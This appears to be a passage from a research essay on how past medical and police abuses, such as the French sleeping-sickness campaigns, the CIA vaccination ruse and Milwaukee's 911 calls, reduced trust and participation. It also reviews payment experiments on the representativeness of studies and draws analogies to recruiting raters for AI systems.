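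The French campaigns against sleeping sickness, a deadly parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies, lasted for decades and reached some places far more often than others, so researchers can compare places with more and less exposure. Between 1921 and 1956, military teams looked for cases in villages in Cameroon and in what are now the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon and the Republic of Congo. *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included spinal taps. One of the drugs, an arsenic compound called atoxyl, caused partial or total blindness in up to 20% of patients, and the teams gave it even to people not known to be ill. A later drug, Lomidine, sometimes led to gangrene or death. Doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans, and it turned out not to prevent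 the disease.

Lowes and Montero used 30 years of records from French military archives to count the years in which teams had visited each area. They matched the areas to household health surveys from 1994 to 2014. The surveys recorded which of nine vaccine doses young children had received. Interviewers also asked some people for a drop of blood for a free anaemia or HIV test, which took only a finger prick. The surveys had no question about trust in medicine, so Lowes and Montero treated refusal of the test as a sign of mistrust.

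Refusing the HIV blood test is the outcome in these studies closest to declining to take part in research. The test was anonymous, so people who agreed to it supplied data without learning their own result. A separate team later offered them another test that would give them their result.

Areas with 15 years of visits had a refusal rate 5.4 percentage points higher than areas the teams never visited. This is a large difference, as only 4.8% of the roughly 71,000 people in the sample refused. The share of the nine doses that children had received was also 5.8 percentage points lower in those areas, compared with an average of 53% among about 51,000 children. Both estimates account for differences in climate, disease, wealth and education, and for earlier contact with missionaries and the slave trade.

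The main threat to these results is that the French did not choose where to go at random. If they concentrated on places where people were already suspicious of outsiders, the campaigns would look more harmful than they were. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for something that had brought the teams to an area but had no other connection with mistrust. They used how well the local soil suits cassava compared with millet. Women soaked cassava at riverbanks, where tsetse flies live, and cassava needs less cleared land than millet, which leaves more bush for the flies. Colonial officials had noticed that sleeping sickness was more common where cassava was grown, and the teams visited those areas more often.

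Using only the differences in visits that the soil predicts, Lowes and Montero estimated that 15 years of visits raised refusals by 8.2 percentage points and lowered vaccination by about 12.5. These larger estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points for the rise in refusals. The interval for vaccination runs from a 27-point fall to a 2-point rise, so it includes no effect. The refusal estimate also cannot hold across the whole range of exposure. The average person in the blood-test sample lived in an area with 12.5 years of visits, which would account for 6.8 points of refusal, but only 4.8% refused.

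Cameroon allows a further check because Britain and France divided it after the First World War, and the British ran no such campaigns in their part, the south of which later rejoined the rest. If cassava soil itself made people refuse blood tests, it should have done so on both sides of the old border. Within 50 kilometres of the border, the soil predicted refusals and missed vaccinations on the French side but predicted neither on the British side. The evidence for this difference is stronger for vaccination than for refusals. If the soil's link to each outcome were the same on both sides, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time for vaccination and 6% for refusals.

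Some people may have refused because they disliked the finger prick or feared the result, but these reasons do not seem to explain the pattern of refusals. Discomfort should not depend on where French teams went 60 years earlier, and refusals of the anaemia test, whose result is less frightening, followed the same pattern as refusals of the HIV test. A shortage of clinics does not seem to explain the findings either. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas were as likely as others to have a clinic nearby and found care no harder to obtain, but more of them had had no contact with a public clinic or hospital in the past year. An effect through people's health is harder to rule out. The teams reused needles, which probably spread hepatitis C, so the campaigns may have changed people's use of medicine by affecting their health as well as their trust.

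### A vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In July 2011 the Pakistani public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and the people who gave them. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates how this affected vaccination rates.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected the propaganda to persuade more parents in districts where Islamist groups had more support. As they explain in a summary for the Cato Institute, they used a national household survey to measure how vaccination rates changed between children born before and after the disclosure, then compared that change across districts with more and less of that support. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. In an earlier version of the paper,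 they estimated the relative decline at 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of support.

The comparison measures the combined effect of the ruse and the Taliban's use of it, so it cannot show the effect of the CIA's deception alone. The Taliban had campaigned against vaccination since the early 2000s, and the disclosure that health workers had taken part in espionage made their accusations more credible. In a 2021 summary of their findings, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann concluded that groups that want to spread mistrust can magnify the damage from such an event.

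Any other change in Islamist strongholds after July 2011, such as increased danger to vaccinators, could also have affected the estimate. If vaccinators avoided those districts, fewer children would have received vaccines whatever their parents believed. However, Medical Xpress (2021) reports that vaccination fell more among girls than among boys, which suggests that parents' decisions played a part, since vaccinators who stayed away would have missed both.

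### How long the effects lasted and how far they spread

The Central African effects are the most persistent. The surveys took place 38 to 58 years after the last recorded campaigns, so many of the people who refused a blood test were too young to have met a French team. Families may have passed the mistrust on. In Cameroon, the number of years in which the teams had visited a person's own ethnic group predicted refusal about twice as strongly as the number of years in which they had visited other groups living in the same place. With only 25 ethnic groups in the data, though, Lowes and Montero could not rule out that the two mattered equally. The Eton of central Cameroon have also kept the memory alive with a song about how painful the injections were.

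For Tuskegee, Alsan and Wanamaker looked mainly at the first years after the disclosure and warn that lasting effects are harder to identify. Baggett (2024), in *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*, describes later University of Georgia research which found that, almost half a century after the disclosure, Black residents close to Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get COVID-19 vaccines. Conditions in the Deep South could again be part of the explanation. The Pakistani study compares children born before and after a single event, so it measures the first reaction but not how long it lasted. Decades of forced injections may well have caused longer-lasting mistrust than one news story, but with only three cases to compare, this is a guess.

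In two of the cases, people avoided medical services that had no part in the abuse. Black men near Tuskegee saw ordinary doctors less, not just the Public Health Service. In Central Africa, parents turned down vaccines offered by their own independent governments. World Bank health projects also did worse in areas the French teams had visited more. Across 215 projects of all kinds, the estimated effect of an average number of visits was enough to lower a health project's rating from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory". Projects outside health showed no such effect. In Pakistan, the measured damage was to vaccination, the service the CIA had exploited.

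The mistrust does not seem to have extended to institutions in general. In opinion surveys from Cameroon and Gabon, Lowes and Montero found no difference between heavily visited areas and others in how much people trusted their neighbours, the police, the courts, local government and other groups. If the same holds for AI, a company with a clean record could lose contributors because of what another company did, while public bodies outside the field would be unaffected. It is unclear whether people would group an AI regulator with the companies or with the government.

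These researchers mostly infer mistrust rather than measure it directly. Alsan and Wanamaker have a direct measure, but only from a single year. Lowes and Montero use the refusals as a sign of mistrust, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann infer a loss of trust from the fall in vaccination.

Most of the outcomes are also uses of medical care, not participation in research or oversight, and mistrust could have a larger or smaller effect on participation. People give up much less by declining to rate chatbot answers than by avoiding a doctor, so a small amount of mistrust might be enough to put them off. But a person who fears a doctor's injection may see nothing to fear in a rating task.

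Even the blood tests would not have produced very skewed data. Suppose that 2% of one half of a population refuses the test and 10% of the other half does, a gap close to the larger estimate for 15 years of visits. If 55% of the first half and 25% of the second would give a certain answer, then 40% of the whole population would give it, compared with 40.6% of participants. The error is small because nearly everyone agrees to the test. If only 10% of the first half and 2% of the second took part, which is the same 8-point gap, the participants' figure would be 50%.

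Researchers who asked Americans directly about joining medical studies found less evidence that the Tuskegee syphilis study had damaged cooperation. According to the history website Bunk, the epidemiologist Ralph Katz and his team spent 14 years on a series of studies, mainly surveys of thousands of people in seven cities, including Tuskegee. Black respondents were twice as wary of taking part in research as white respondents but just as willing to do so when asked, and those who knew about the syphilis study were no less willing than those who did not. However, the surveys recorded only what people said they would do, and they could have missed the most mistrustful people, who may have declined to answer.

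## Consent records and payment experiments: who agrees when invited

Surveys like Katz's record what people say they would do, whereas consent records show what they did when researchers invited them. Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, searched for every published health study that reported consent by race or ethnicity. They found 20, nearly all mainly American, covering more than 70,000 people's decisions. For each group, they divided the number who agreed by the number invited, so the rate excludes people who were never invited.

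| Type of study | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and other studies without treatment (3) | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.1% |
| Clinical trials (10) | 41.8% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Surgery trials (7) | 47.8% | 65.8% (all minorities) | 65.8% (all minorities) |

Only the difference between Hispanic and White patients in the clinical trials was statistically significant. In the interview studies, if 83.5% of White people agree, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among Black people is about 81% to 84%. The estimate for Black people is much less precise in the clinical trials, where the same calculation gives a range of 36% to 51%.

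### Few invitations, or few acceptances?

Wendler and colleagues did find large differences in who received an invitation. CASS, a 1970s trial of heart surgery, invited 2,065 White patients and 30 minority patients. Minorities made up 17% of the US population, so a proportionate number would have been roughly 356. Another heart trial, BARI, invited 3,832 White patients and 16 others. Invited minority patients agreed more often than White patients, by 43% to 37% in CASS and 63% to 48% in BARI, although the final participant numbers alone could have suggested that they were refusing. Wendler and colleagues call both differences significant, but 30 and 16 people are too few to support that. They concluded that researchers should work on access to studies rather than on changing minority attitudes.

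The consent rates are good evidence against the idea that Black Americans generally refuse research when asked. They are weaker evidence that mistrust doesn't matter, partly because some studies didn't count everyone they approached as invited. One of the interview studies, a national health survey, calculated its rate only for adults whose details the interviewer had already obtained on a first visit. Another asked parents for access to their child's vaccination records after they had answered questions by phone. These rates leave out people who shut the door or hung up at once.

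The clinical trials have a similar problem because researchers could invite only patients they knew about. If the Tuskegee disclosure made some Black men stop seeing doctors, those men would appear in these records as people nobody invited. Poor access and mistrust are therefore not always separate explanations.

Wendler and colleagues also did not measure attitudes. They accept that minority patients may mistrust research more but have other reasons to join, such as the chance to see a doctor in a country that does not guarantee health care. Results also varied a lot around the averages. Minority patients were more willing than White patients to join some studies and less willing to join others, which suggests that willingness depended more on the study than on the group.

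### The Chicago payment experiment

The COVID-19 antibody study in Chicago produced a very different result. Between December 2020 and March 2021, researchers posted blood-collection kits to 882 randomly chosen addresses and asked one adult in each household to return a sample. A letter in the package offered $0, $100 or $500, an amount the researchers had assigned at random. Dutz and colleagues then compared participation across neighbourhoods:

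| Payment | Households invited | Majority-White neighbourhoods | Majority-non-White neighbourhoods | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 374 | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.5 points |
| $100 | 374 | 25.9% | 11.3% | 14.6 points |
| $500 | 134 | 30.0% | 28.7% | 1.3 points |

Paying households $100 raised participation everywhere, but it widened the gap between majority-White neighbourhoods and others because it persuaded many more households in the majority-White ones. Paying $500 added little participation in majority-White neighbourhoods but more than doubled it in the others, which nearly closed the gap. The gap between richer and poorer neighbourhoods also widened and then narrowed, from 7.5 points without payment to 14.6 at $100 and 4.3 at $500.

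These gaps would have affected the study's findings. On a ten-point index of local COVID-19 risk, the invited households' neighbourhoods averaged 5.3. The neighbourhoods of unpaid participants averaged 4.1 and those of participants paid $100 averaged 3.9, so a study offering either amount would have overrepresented safer areas. At $500, the average matched that of the invited households. Reweighting did not correct the unpaid and $100 samples because, even among neighbourhoods with a similar racial mix and level of poverty, the ones that supplied participants were healthier.

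### How random payment separates hesitancy from non-contact

In an ordinary postal study, researchers cannot tell whether a household that returned no sample never opened the package (non-contact) or read the letter and declined (hesitancy). In Chicago, people learned how much they would be paid only after opening the package, so the amount could not have influenced whether they opened it. Random assignment also made the three payment groups alike on average. If more people took part at $500 than at $100, the extra participants must have been people who would have read the letter and turned down $100.

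Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2023), in *Representation and Hesitancy in Population Health Research*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Participation is the share of households contacted multiplied by the share of contacted households that accept the offer. They assumed that everyone who read the letter would accept $500, so participation at $500 equals the contact rate. The hesitancy rate at a lower payment is then:

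hesitancy = 1 − (participation at that payment / participation at $500)

At $100, 61% of contacted households in majority-non-White neighbourhoods did not take part (1 − 11.3/28.7), compared with 14% in majority-White neighbourhoods (1 − 25.9/30.0). With no payment, the rates were 85% and 70%. About 71% of households were not reached, and this share hardly differed between the two kinds of neighbourhood. Dutz and colleagues calculated that if contacted households in majority-non-White neighbourhoods had been no more hesitant than those in majority-White ones, their participation at $100 would have been 24.8%, which would have removed 93% of the gap.

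The assumption about $500 may be too strong, so the researchers also let up to a quarter of contacted households refuse that amount. Hesitancy still differed clearly between neighbourhoods. But the assumption hides some mistrust, because it counts people who would not send blood to a university at any price, or who threw the package away because they did not trust the sender, as people the researchers failed to contact. The method measures reluctance that $500 can overcome and may miss the deepest mistrust.

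The sample was also small, with only 125 households taking part, about 39 of them at $500. The 1.3-point gap at that payment has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a substantial gap could remain. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in hesitancy runs from 14 to 80 points at $100, and the interval with no payment includes zero.

### How much of hesitancy is mistrust

People may hesitate because of time, discomfort or privacy as well as mistrust. Dutz and colleagues could rule out one other motive, wanting to know one's own antibody status, because the letter said people would not learn their results. They point to other research in which Black patients were more likely than White patients to cite trust, privacy and racism as reasons for declining a trial, while White patients more often cited practical obstacles and other illnesses. But nobody asked the Chicago households about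 trust, so someone who refused $100 and would have accepted $500 might have wanted compensation for the risk of mistreatment or only for the inconvenience.

Differences in income can explain a racial gap in participation without any difference in trust. HealthDay's *One roadblock keeps most cancer patients from joining clinical trials* describes an analysis of more than 12,000 cancer patients in northeast Ohio, 5% of whom had joined a treatment trial. Black patients were 30% less likely than White patients to join, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once researchers accounted for income. University Hospitals, which treated the patients, argues in *What prevents more cancer patients from enrolling in potentially life-saving clinical trials?* (2025) for covering travel, lodging, childcare and lost wages. However, the analysis covered everyone in treatment, whether or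 not they had been invited to a trial, so it cannot distinguish patients who were hesitant from those who were never asked. The loss of statistical significance also does not prove that race had no effect of its own.

### Payment in other studies

The RETAIN study tested payment in two real clinical trials by offering people $0, $200 or $500 to enrol. Payment raised enrolment in a trial that helped people with depression stop smoking, but not in one about walking. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined who had responded to payment in the smoking trial. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, both payments eliminated the enrolment gap between Black and White participants (*What Would It Take to Make Clinical Trials More Diverse?*, 2026). Gaps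 by sex, education and age also narrowed, but by amounts that chance could explain.

Benson and colleagues claim only "reduced enrollment gaps". Their caution is sensible, since the smoking trial supplied only 454 people for the analysis and RETAIN was mainly meant to test how payment affects overall enrolment. Still, these people were deciding whether to join an actual trial, and the result agrees with the Chicago finding at $500.

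Larger experiments have tested much smaller sums, with mixed results. Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues invited about 26,000 University of Pennsylvania patients to join a biobank, a store of donated samples linked to medical records (*Messaging informed by behavioral economics and representativeness in clinical research enrollment*, 2026). In the last of four trials, 2.5% of Black and Hispanic patients enrolled when offered no payment, and 6.8% when offered $25. Lottery tickets worked about as well. This is a large proportional increase, but 93% of those offered $25 still did not enrol. The result also doesn't establish that the gap with White patients narrowed, because payment could have had the same effect on them. Penn LDI's *$25 Nearly Doubled Black and Hispanic Clinical Trial Enrollment* (2026) reports that the payments raised enrolment "across the board".

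The same sum appears to have raised enrolment less among Black and Hispanic patients in California. Jacobson, Molina-Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives to Increase Diversity of Older Participants*, sent 44,844 patients of a county health system a message about an online memory study that took 10 to 30 minutes to join. A $25 gift card raised enrolment from 0.8% to 1.1%. The odds of enrolling (the number who enrol divided by the number who don't) rose by about 60% among White patients, 6% among Black patients and not at all among Hispanic patients. Black and Hispanic patients were already less likely than White patients to enrol without payment, so if these estimates are right, the gift card widened the gap.

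They may not be right, because only 16 of the 2,014 Black patients who received the plain message enrolled, and the confidence interval for the gift card's effect on Black patients ranges from halving the odds of enrolling to doubling them. The card was also for Amazon, which older Black and Hispanic people may use less, and telecommunications rules kept the word "dollar" out of the message. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that such a study might do better to spend the money on building connections and trust with under-represented groups, but they did not test this.

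Researchers at a cancer centre in St Louis could see who had opened an invitation, which the Chicago researchers could only estimate. Ping, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Financial Incentives on Electronic Health Record–Driven Recruitment*, sent 1,200 patients a message through their online medical records about a survey that did not exist, and recorded who read it and who clicked "I'm interested". Patients from minority groups were less likely to open the message. Of those who opened it, about 22% of minority patients and 40% of White patients said they were interested. These figures are approximate because the published counts of who opened the message do not quite add up. Non-contact and hesitancy therefore both contributed to the gap, whereas in Chicago hesitancy explained almost all of it.

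An offer of $20 raised the response rate from 7% to 13% among minority patients and from 18% to 19% among White patients. This difference in the effect of payment could be due to chance, because the trial was too small to test it.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement can be explained if each person has a minimum offer they would accept, counting money, medical benefit and anything else they value. An offer below almost everyone's minimum attracts few people from any group, so the gap in participation is small in percentage points. As the offer improves, it meets the minimums of the more willing group first, and the gap widens. The gap narrows again once the offer is good enough for most of the other group too. Chicago's three payments fit this pattern, with the widest gap at the middle payment. A payment can therefore make a sample more or less representative, depending on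 how large the payment is and how demanding the task is.

This does not fully account for the consent records that Wendler and colleagues collected. An offer that nearly everyone accepts can hide differences in willingness, but fewer than half of White and Black patients agreed to join the clinical trials, so a large difference should have been visible. The patients' circumstances probably matter. They were already in medical care, so the invitations missed people who mistrusted doctors enough to stay away. Those invited also stood to gain a possible treatment for their own illness. The Chicago households, by contrast, received an unsolicited package from a university that asked for a blood sample and would not tell them the result.

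The invitee's relationship with the sender may also matter, but there is little direct evidence. In one of their trials, Fanaroff and colleagues randomly varied whether the invitation came from the research team or from a clinic the patient had visited in the past three months. Among 1,902 Black and Hispanic patients, 1.0% of those invited by the researchers enrolled, compared with 1.8% of those invited by the clinic. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.12) and amounts to fewer than ten people if the two groups were equal in size. The St Louis invitation came through the patients' own cancer centre, so a clinic's name doesn't guarantee a good response.

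An invitation to rate chatbot answers is usually more like the Chicago package than a doctor's offer of treatment, because people often don't know the company and get little from the task except the pay. A developer that goes from paying nothing to paying a little could therefore get more raters but a less representative group. To find out, it could copy the Chicago design by inviting a random sample of people, varying the pay at random, revealing the amount only after they open the invitation, and comparing who accepts. Asking everyone about trust before the offer would help show whether mistrustful people need more money to take part, though it would miss anyone who didn't answer.

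### Is high payment an undue inducement?

Large payments may be unethical even if they are effective. In *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)* (2019), Scott Halpern, Alisa Stephens-Shields and their team set out and tested the usual objections, that money may blunt people's sense of the risks (undue inducement) or mainly draw in the poor (unjust inducement). Physician's Weekly explains that the researchers would reject each concern if the confidence interval for a harmful interaction stayed below an odds ratio of 2.0. An interaction here means a change in how strongly something like perceived risk affected enrolment. Benson and colleagues report that payment was neither an undue nor an unjust inducement in either trial. The standard is fairly lenient, since it could let through an effect of nearly that size, and editorialists who commented on the original results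 reached different conclusions from those of the researchers.

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, they could watch a video in favour of eating insects or one against it. The higher payment made them more likely to choose the favourable video (89% at $30, 81% at $3), the kind of bias that critics of high payment fear. Ambuehl then had the students look at, touch and smell the insects, and asked for the lowest sum they would now accept. Students who had agreed to eat them for less than that sum had made a mistake. About a fifth of decisions at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30.

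When Ambuehl allowed that the offer and the videos might have distorted the students' later valuations, total losses rose with payment, but so did total gains. No weighting of losses against gains justified permitting the transaction at $3 and forbidding it at $30. In a second experiment, people accepted between €20 and €80 for a risk of losing €100. Mistakes were common, but higher payment did not substantially increase them.

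Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that payment does not seem to distort people's judgement of risk. They object that a large sum can make people act against their own will even when they understand the risks perfectly, as when someone distrusts the researchers and does not want to take part, but needs the money too much to refuse. Ambuehl's experiments do not refute this, because someone can be better off by their own judgement and still feel that they had no real choice. Until there is better evidence, Al and colleagues would limit incentives to about €100, on top of expenses and compensation for people's time.

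Al and colleagues attribute the opposing view to Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch, among others. On that view, an ethics committee should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks, and the greater danger is exploiting people by paying them too little. Al and colleagues reply that exploitation concerns fair compensation for time and burden, and that nobody is entitled to extra money meant only to persuade them.

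A €100 limit would have had a drawback in Chicago, where $100 produced the widest gap of the three payments. Part of the $500 might count as compensation for a single blood sample, but hardly most of it. Al and colleagues also worry that high payments shift the burden of research onto poor people. That did not happen much in Chicago, where participants paid $500 lived in neighbourhoods where 37% of households were poor, compared with 36% for everyone invited. The worry applies more to healthy people who volunteer for trials repeatedly, among whom poor people are already over-represented.

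Al and colleagues base their high standard of consent partly on people's special interest in what happens to their bodies, and they distinguish trials from ordinary jobs. Rating chatbot answers is much closer to an ordinary job, so their case for a limit is weaker there. But their example of the reluctant participant easily applies to an annotator who mistrusts an AI company and needs the income. Higher pay would add that person's ratings to the data without giving them more reason to trust the company.

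## Reporting records: calls to the police and to city services

Calls to the police and complaints to city offices resemble AI incident reports more closely than medical studies do, because nobody invites or pays people to report. These calls and complaints also leave dated records, often millions, so researchers can check what people did after an authority's misconduct became public.

But the records leave out events that nobody reported, as do the complaints that Dai and colleagues studied, so a fall in calls can mean fewer events or less reporting. If crime calls in a district fall from 1,000 a month to 800, crime may have fallen by 20%, or residents may have become 20% less likely to call. Crime could also have risen by 25% while calls per crime fell by 36%.

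### The Milwaukee dispute

In October 2004, a group of white Milwaukee police officers, most of them off duty, beat an unarmed Black man named Frank Jude, breaking his nose, kicking his head and pushing a pen into his ears. Most residents learned of it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* ran the story on its front page with a photograph of his swollen face. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) tested whether people became less likely to report crime by calling 911 after the story ran.

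They counted weekly crime calls in 596 small neighbourhoods from March 2004 to December 2005. They fitted a straight trend line to the weeks before the story and a curve to the weeks after it, allowing for the time of year, differences between neighbourhoods and the number of crimes the police recorded. They extended the straight line past February 2005 to estimate how many calls people would have made if the story had never appeared.

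Calls fell below the line by a total of about 22,200 over the following year, in a city with roughly 110,000 such calls in the period. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of this shortfall, and their calls stayed below the line for more than a year. In white neighbourhoods, calls dipped and then rose above the line within a year. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, increased after the story, so a general problem with the 911 system does not explain the drop.

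The estimate depends heavily on extending the trend from before the story. Desmond and colleagues found no sudden drop when the story appeared, only a gap that opened over the following months. Before the story, calls had been rising by about 0.4% a week after their adjustments, which adds up to 18% over 47 weeks. Many of the missing calls would therefore have been made only if this rise had continued. The data also covered just 22 months. Most calendar months appeared once before the story and once after it, so it is hard to tell a seasonal pattern from a trend or from an effect of the story.

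Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reran the analysis and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the 47th after the story and the last in the data. A fitted curve is especially sensitive to points at its ends, because fitting those points also changes its height in the middle. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant fall in calls about crime overall or violent crime. Zoorob also found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole when using methods that rely on the weeks close to the story.

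Desmond and colleagues defended their finding in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), which discusses how temperature and the seasons affect crime. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (2024), Ang, Bencsik and colleagues describe both of Desmond and colleagues' papers as claiming that calls from Black neighbourhoods fell, and they consider the question unresolved.

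Neither side found that people abruptly stopped calling, and a result that disappears without one week of data is too fragile to support the figure of 22,200. Calls from Black neighbourhoods may still have declined gradually. If crime rose, even an unchanged number of calls would mean that people were reporting a smaller share of it. Milwaukee had 87 homicides between March and August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. Police figures can't reliably show whether other crime rose too, because they depend largely on what people report.

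Results from other incidents are mixed. In Milwaukee, Desmond and colleagues estimated that calls fell after news of another local police beating and after New York police killed Sean Bell in 2006, but rose after a transit officer in Oakland killed Oscar Grant in 2009. *The impact of police violence on communities* (Strom and Wire, 2024) used the same kind of design in a different city and found that residents' calls fell in majority-Black neighbourhoods after a death caused by police. Officers also initiated fewer stops and other activities in those neighbourhoods, and slightly more in white ones. Residents may have been responding to this change in policing as well as to the death.

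### Comparing calls with gunshots

Call counts again gave contradictory results after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020. In *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd*, Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald (2022) compared calls in New York and Los Angeles in the weeks just before and after the murder. In New York, calls about property crime and nuisances such as vandalism and disputes went up. In Los Angeles, calls about violent and property crime hardly changed, while nuisance calls fell sharply. Most of these changes lasted two to five weeks. Brantingham and colleagues concluded that the public cooperated with the police much as before. But calls in New York may also have gone up because there was more crime to report.

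Ang and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of crime that does not depend on people reporting it. They used microphones that many American cities have installed on buildings to detect gunfire. A computer works out where a shot came from using the slight differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. For 13 cities, Ang and colleagues divided the number of 911 calls to the police by the number of shots detected in the same neighbourhoods, and called the result the call-to-shot ratio.

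In the 2024 version of the paper, they compared this ratio with opinion surveys from early 2020. Across 11 of the cities, calls per shot were about 56% lower where the share of people with an unfavourable view of the police was 10 percentage points higher. Calls per resident had no clear connection with opinion. Eleven cities are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but Ang and colleagues also found that calls per shot fell within a city when opinion of its police worsened.

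After Floyd's murder the ratio fell by about half and stayed low until the end of 2020. It fell by nearly half in New York too, although Brantingham and colleagues had found more calls there. The two studies covered different types of calls and different parts of the city, but the contrast shows how much the conclusion can depend on whether researchers account for the amount of crime.

The fall in calls per gunshot partly reflects the rise in gunfire, so it doesn't show that people became half as likely to report a crime. Detected gunfire more than doubled in the weeks after the murder, while calls dropped by nearly 25%. Suppose a district has 1,000 calls and 5 shots a week, or 200 calls per shot. If shots double to 10 and calls fall to 750, the ratio drops by 62%, to 75. If residents had kept making 1,000 calls, it would still have dropped by half, to 100. The ratio includes calls about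 every kind of crime, most of which have nothing to do with guns, so a halving would reflect less willingness to report only if burglaries, assaults and other crimes had increased as much as gunfire.

Ang and colleagues ran two checks that reduce this problem. When they counted only calls about gunshots, the ratio fell by 22%. These calls rose relative to detected shots for the first four weeks, during the protests, and then declined. When they added burglar alarms and other automatic alarms to the gunshots, as a rough measure of property crime, the ratio fell by roughly 30%. The 22% estimate is probably the best measure of how people's reporting changed, because it compares reports of gunshots with a count of gunshots.

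### Objections to the microphones

The microphones can mistake fireworks, helicopters and backfiring cars for gunshots. If these errors were constant, they would not matter much, because they would affect the ratio equally before and after the murder. Fireworks are a more serious problem because people set off unusually many in the summer of 2020. The extra false detections would lower the ratio even if people were just as likely to report gunshots as before.

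To check whether fireworks had inflated the count of detected shots, Ang and colleagues replaced it with the number of people killed or injured by gunfire. Calls per casualty fell by around 75%, so fireworks cannot have produced the whole rise in apparent gun violence. But they still counted calls of every kind, so the check does not confirm the 22% estimate for calls about gunshots. Fireworks could have raised or lowered that estimate, because people also mistake them for gunfire and call the police.

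Civil-rights groups object that cities have placed the microphones mostly in minority neighbourhoods, where the alerts can be used to justify more policing. Critics also doubt that the companies running the microphones are independent, given the companies' close ties to the police. The study's results may not apply to richer areas, because the neighbourhoods it covered had median incomes 15% lower, and a Black share of the population 50% higher, than their cities as a whole.

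Another possibility is that the police changed their behaviour, not the public. In some cities the call records include stops that officers start themselves, and officers may have made fewer of these after the murder. Excluding these stops, the ratio still fell by more than half. Response times barely changed in the three cities with data, so slower responses probably did not discourage people from calling.

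Even with better microphones, the study would have no unaffected city for comparison, because every city heard the news at once. Anything else that changed in late May 2020 could therefore have contributed to the results. Ang and colleagues adjusted for the season and for how much time people spent at home during the pandemic, but they could not adjust for every other change.

### What crime victims said

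This study also has evidence on people's reasons, which most of the research on medical abuse lacks. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of Americans whether they have been victims of crime, whether they told the police and, if not, why not. Ang and colleagues counted an incident as unreported because of mistrust if the victim's main reason was that the police would not think it important, would be ineffective, or would be biased or cause trouble. All of these answers fit institutional mistrust, but only the last expresses fear of the police. Victims who gave the other answers may simply have thought that reporting was a waste of time.

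In 2020, victims left about 12.8% of incidents unreported for these reasons. The share was 1.6 percentage points higher after May than before, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 3.2 points. Ang and colleagues (2023) estimated a similar rise of 1.5 points, with a smaller margin of error, in an earlier analysis of almost three times as many incidents from January 2019 to August 2021. In both analyses, the share of incidents that victims didn't report because they considered them private or minor did not clearly change, so the rise was not simply a sign that people had become less inclined to report crime in general.

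The survey supports the idea that mistrust reduced reporting, but by much less than the call-to-shot ratio suggests. If victims had been reporting 40 of every 100 incidents, a halving would have left another 20 unreported. In the survey, victims attributed only one or two more to mistrust. The survey covers the whole country, not just neighbourhoods with microphones, and it leaves out witnesses, who may be quicker than victims to decide that a call is not worth making. Even so, this difference is another reason not to treat the fall of about half in the ratio as a measure of lost trust.

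### Did mistreated groups withdraw more?

The ratio fell by similar proportions in majority-Black, majority-Hispanic and majority-white neighbourhoods, and if anything it fell more in the white ones. It should have fallen most in Black neighbourhoods if people withdrew mainly because the police had harmed their own group. Opinions of the police also worsened among Black, Hispanic, white and Asian Americans. These results count against the idea that only historically mistreated groups withdraw after an institution does wrong. They also differ from the findings on Tuskegee, where the drop in doctor visits came mainly from men who had most in common with the victims.

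The reason may be that millions of people saw the video of Floyd's death, so even those who had never had trouble with the police could judge how they behaved. White residents may also have had a different motive from Black residents, fearing that the police would harm their neighbours rather than themselves. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that some white residents of Los Angeles may have hesitated to call the police on Black and Hispanic neighbours, though they had no data on individual callers to test this.

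Less famous incidents seem to have had more uneven effects. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023), in *The Impact of Police Shootings on Gun Violence and Civilian Cooperation*, studied police shootings in Minneapolis between 2010 and 2018, most of which received little attention. They compared blocks close to a shooting with blocks further away, before and after it happened. Detected gunfire rose by 3–6% in the nearby blocks, while the number of gunshots that residents reported did not clearly change, so they estimated that the reporting rate had fallen by 4–6%. The change came entirely from minority neighbourhoods. The effect is small and depends on treating an unclear change in reports as no change. But the study has the comparison group that research on Floyd's murder lacks, and it suggests that which residents withdraw may depend on whether they hear about the misconduct.

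When people report less, an office that relies on reports learns about fewer incidents, but each group's share of the reports stays the same only if every group reduces its reporting by the same proportion.

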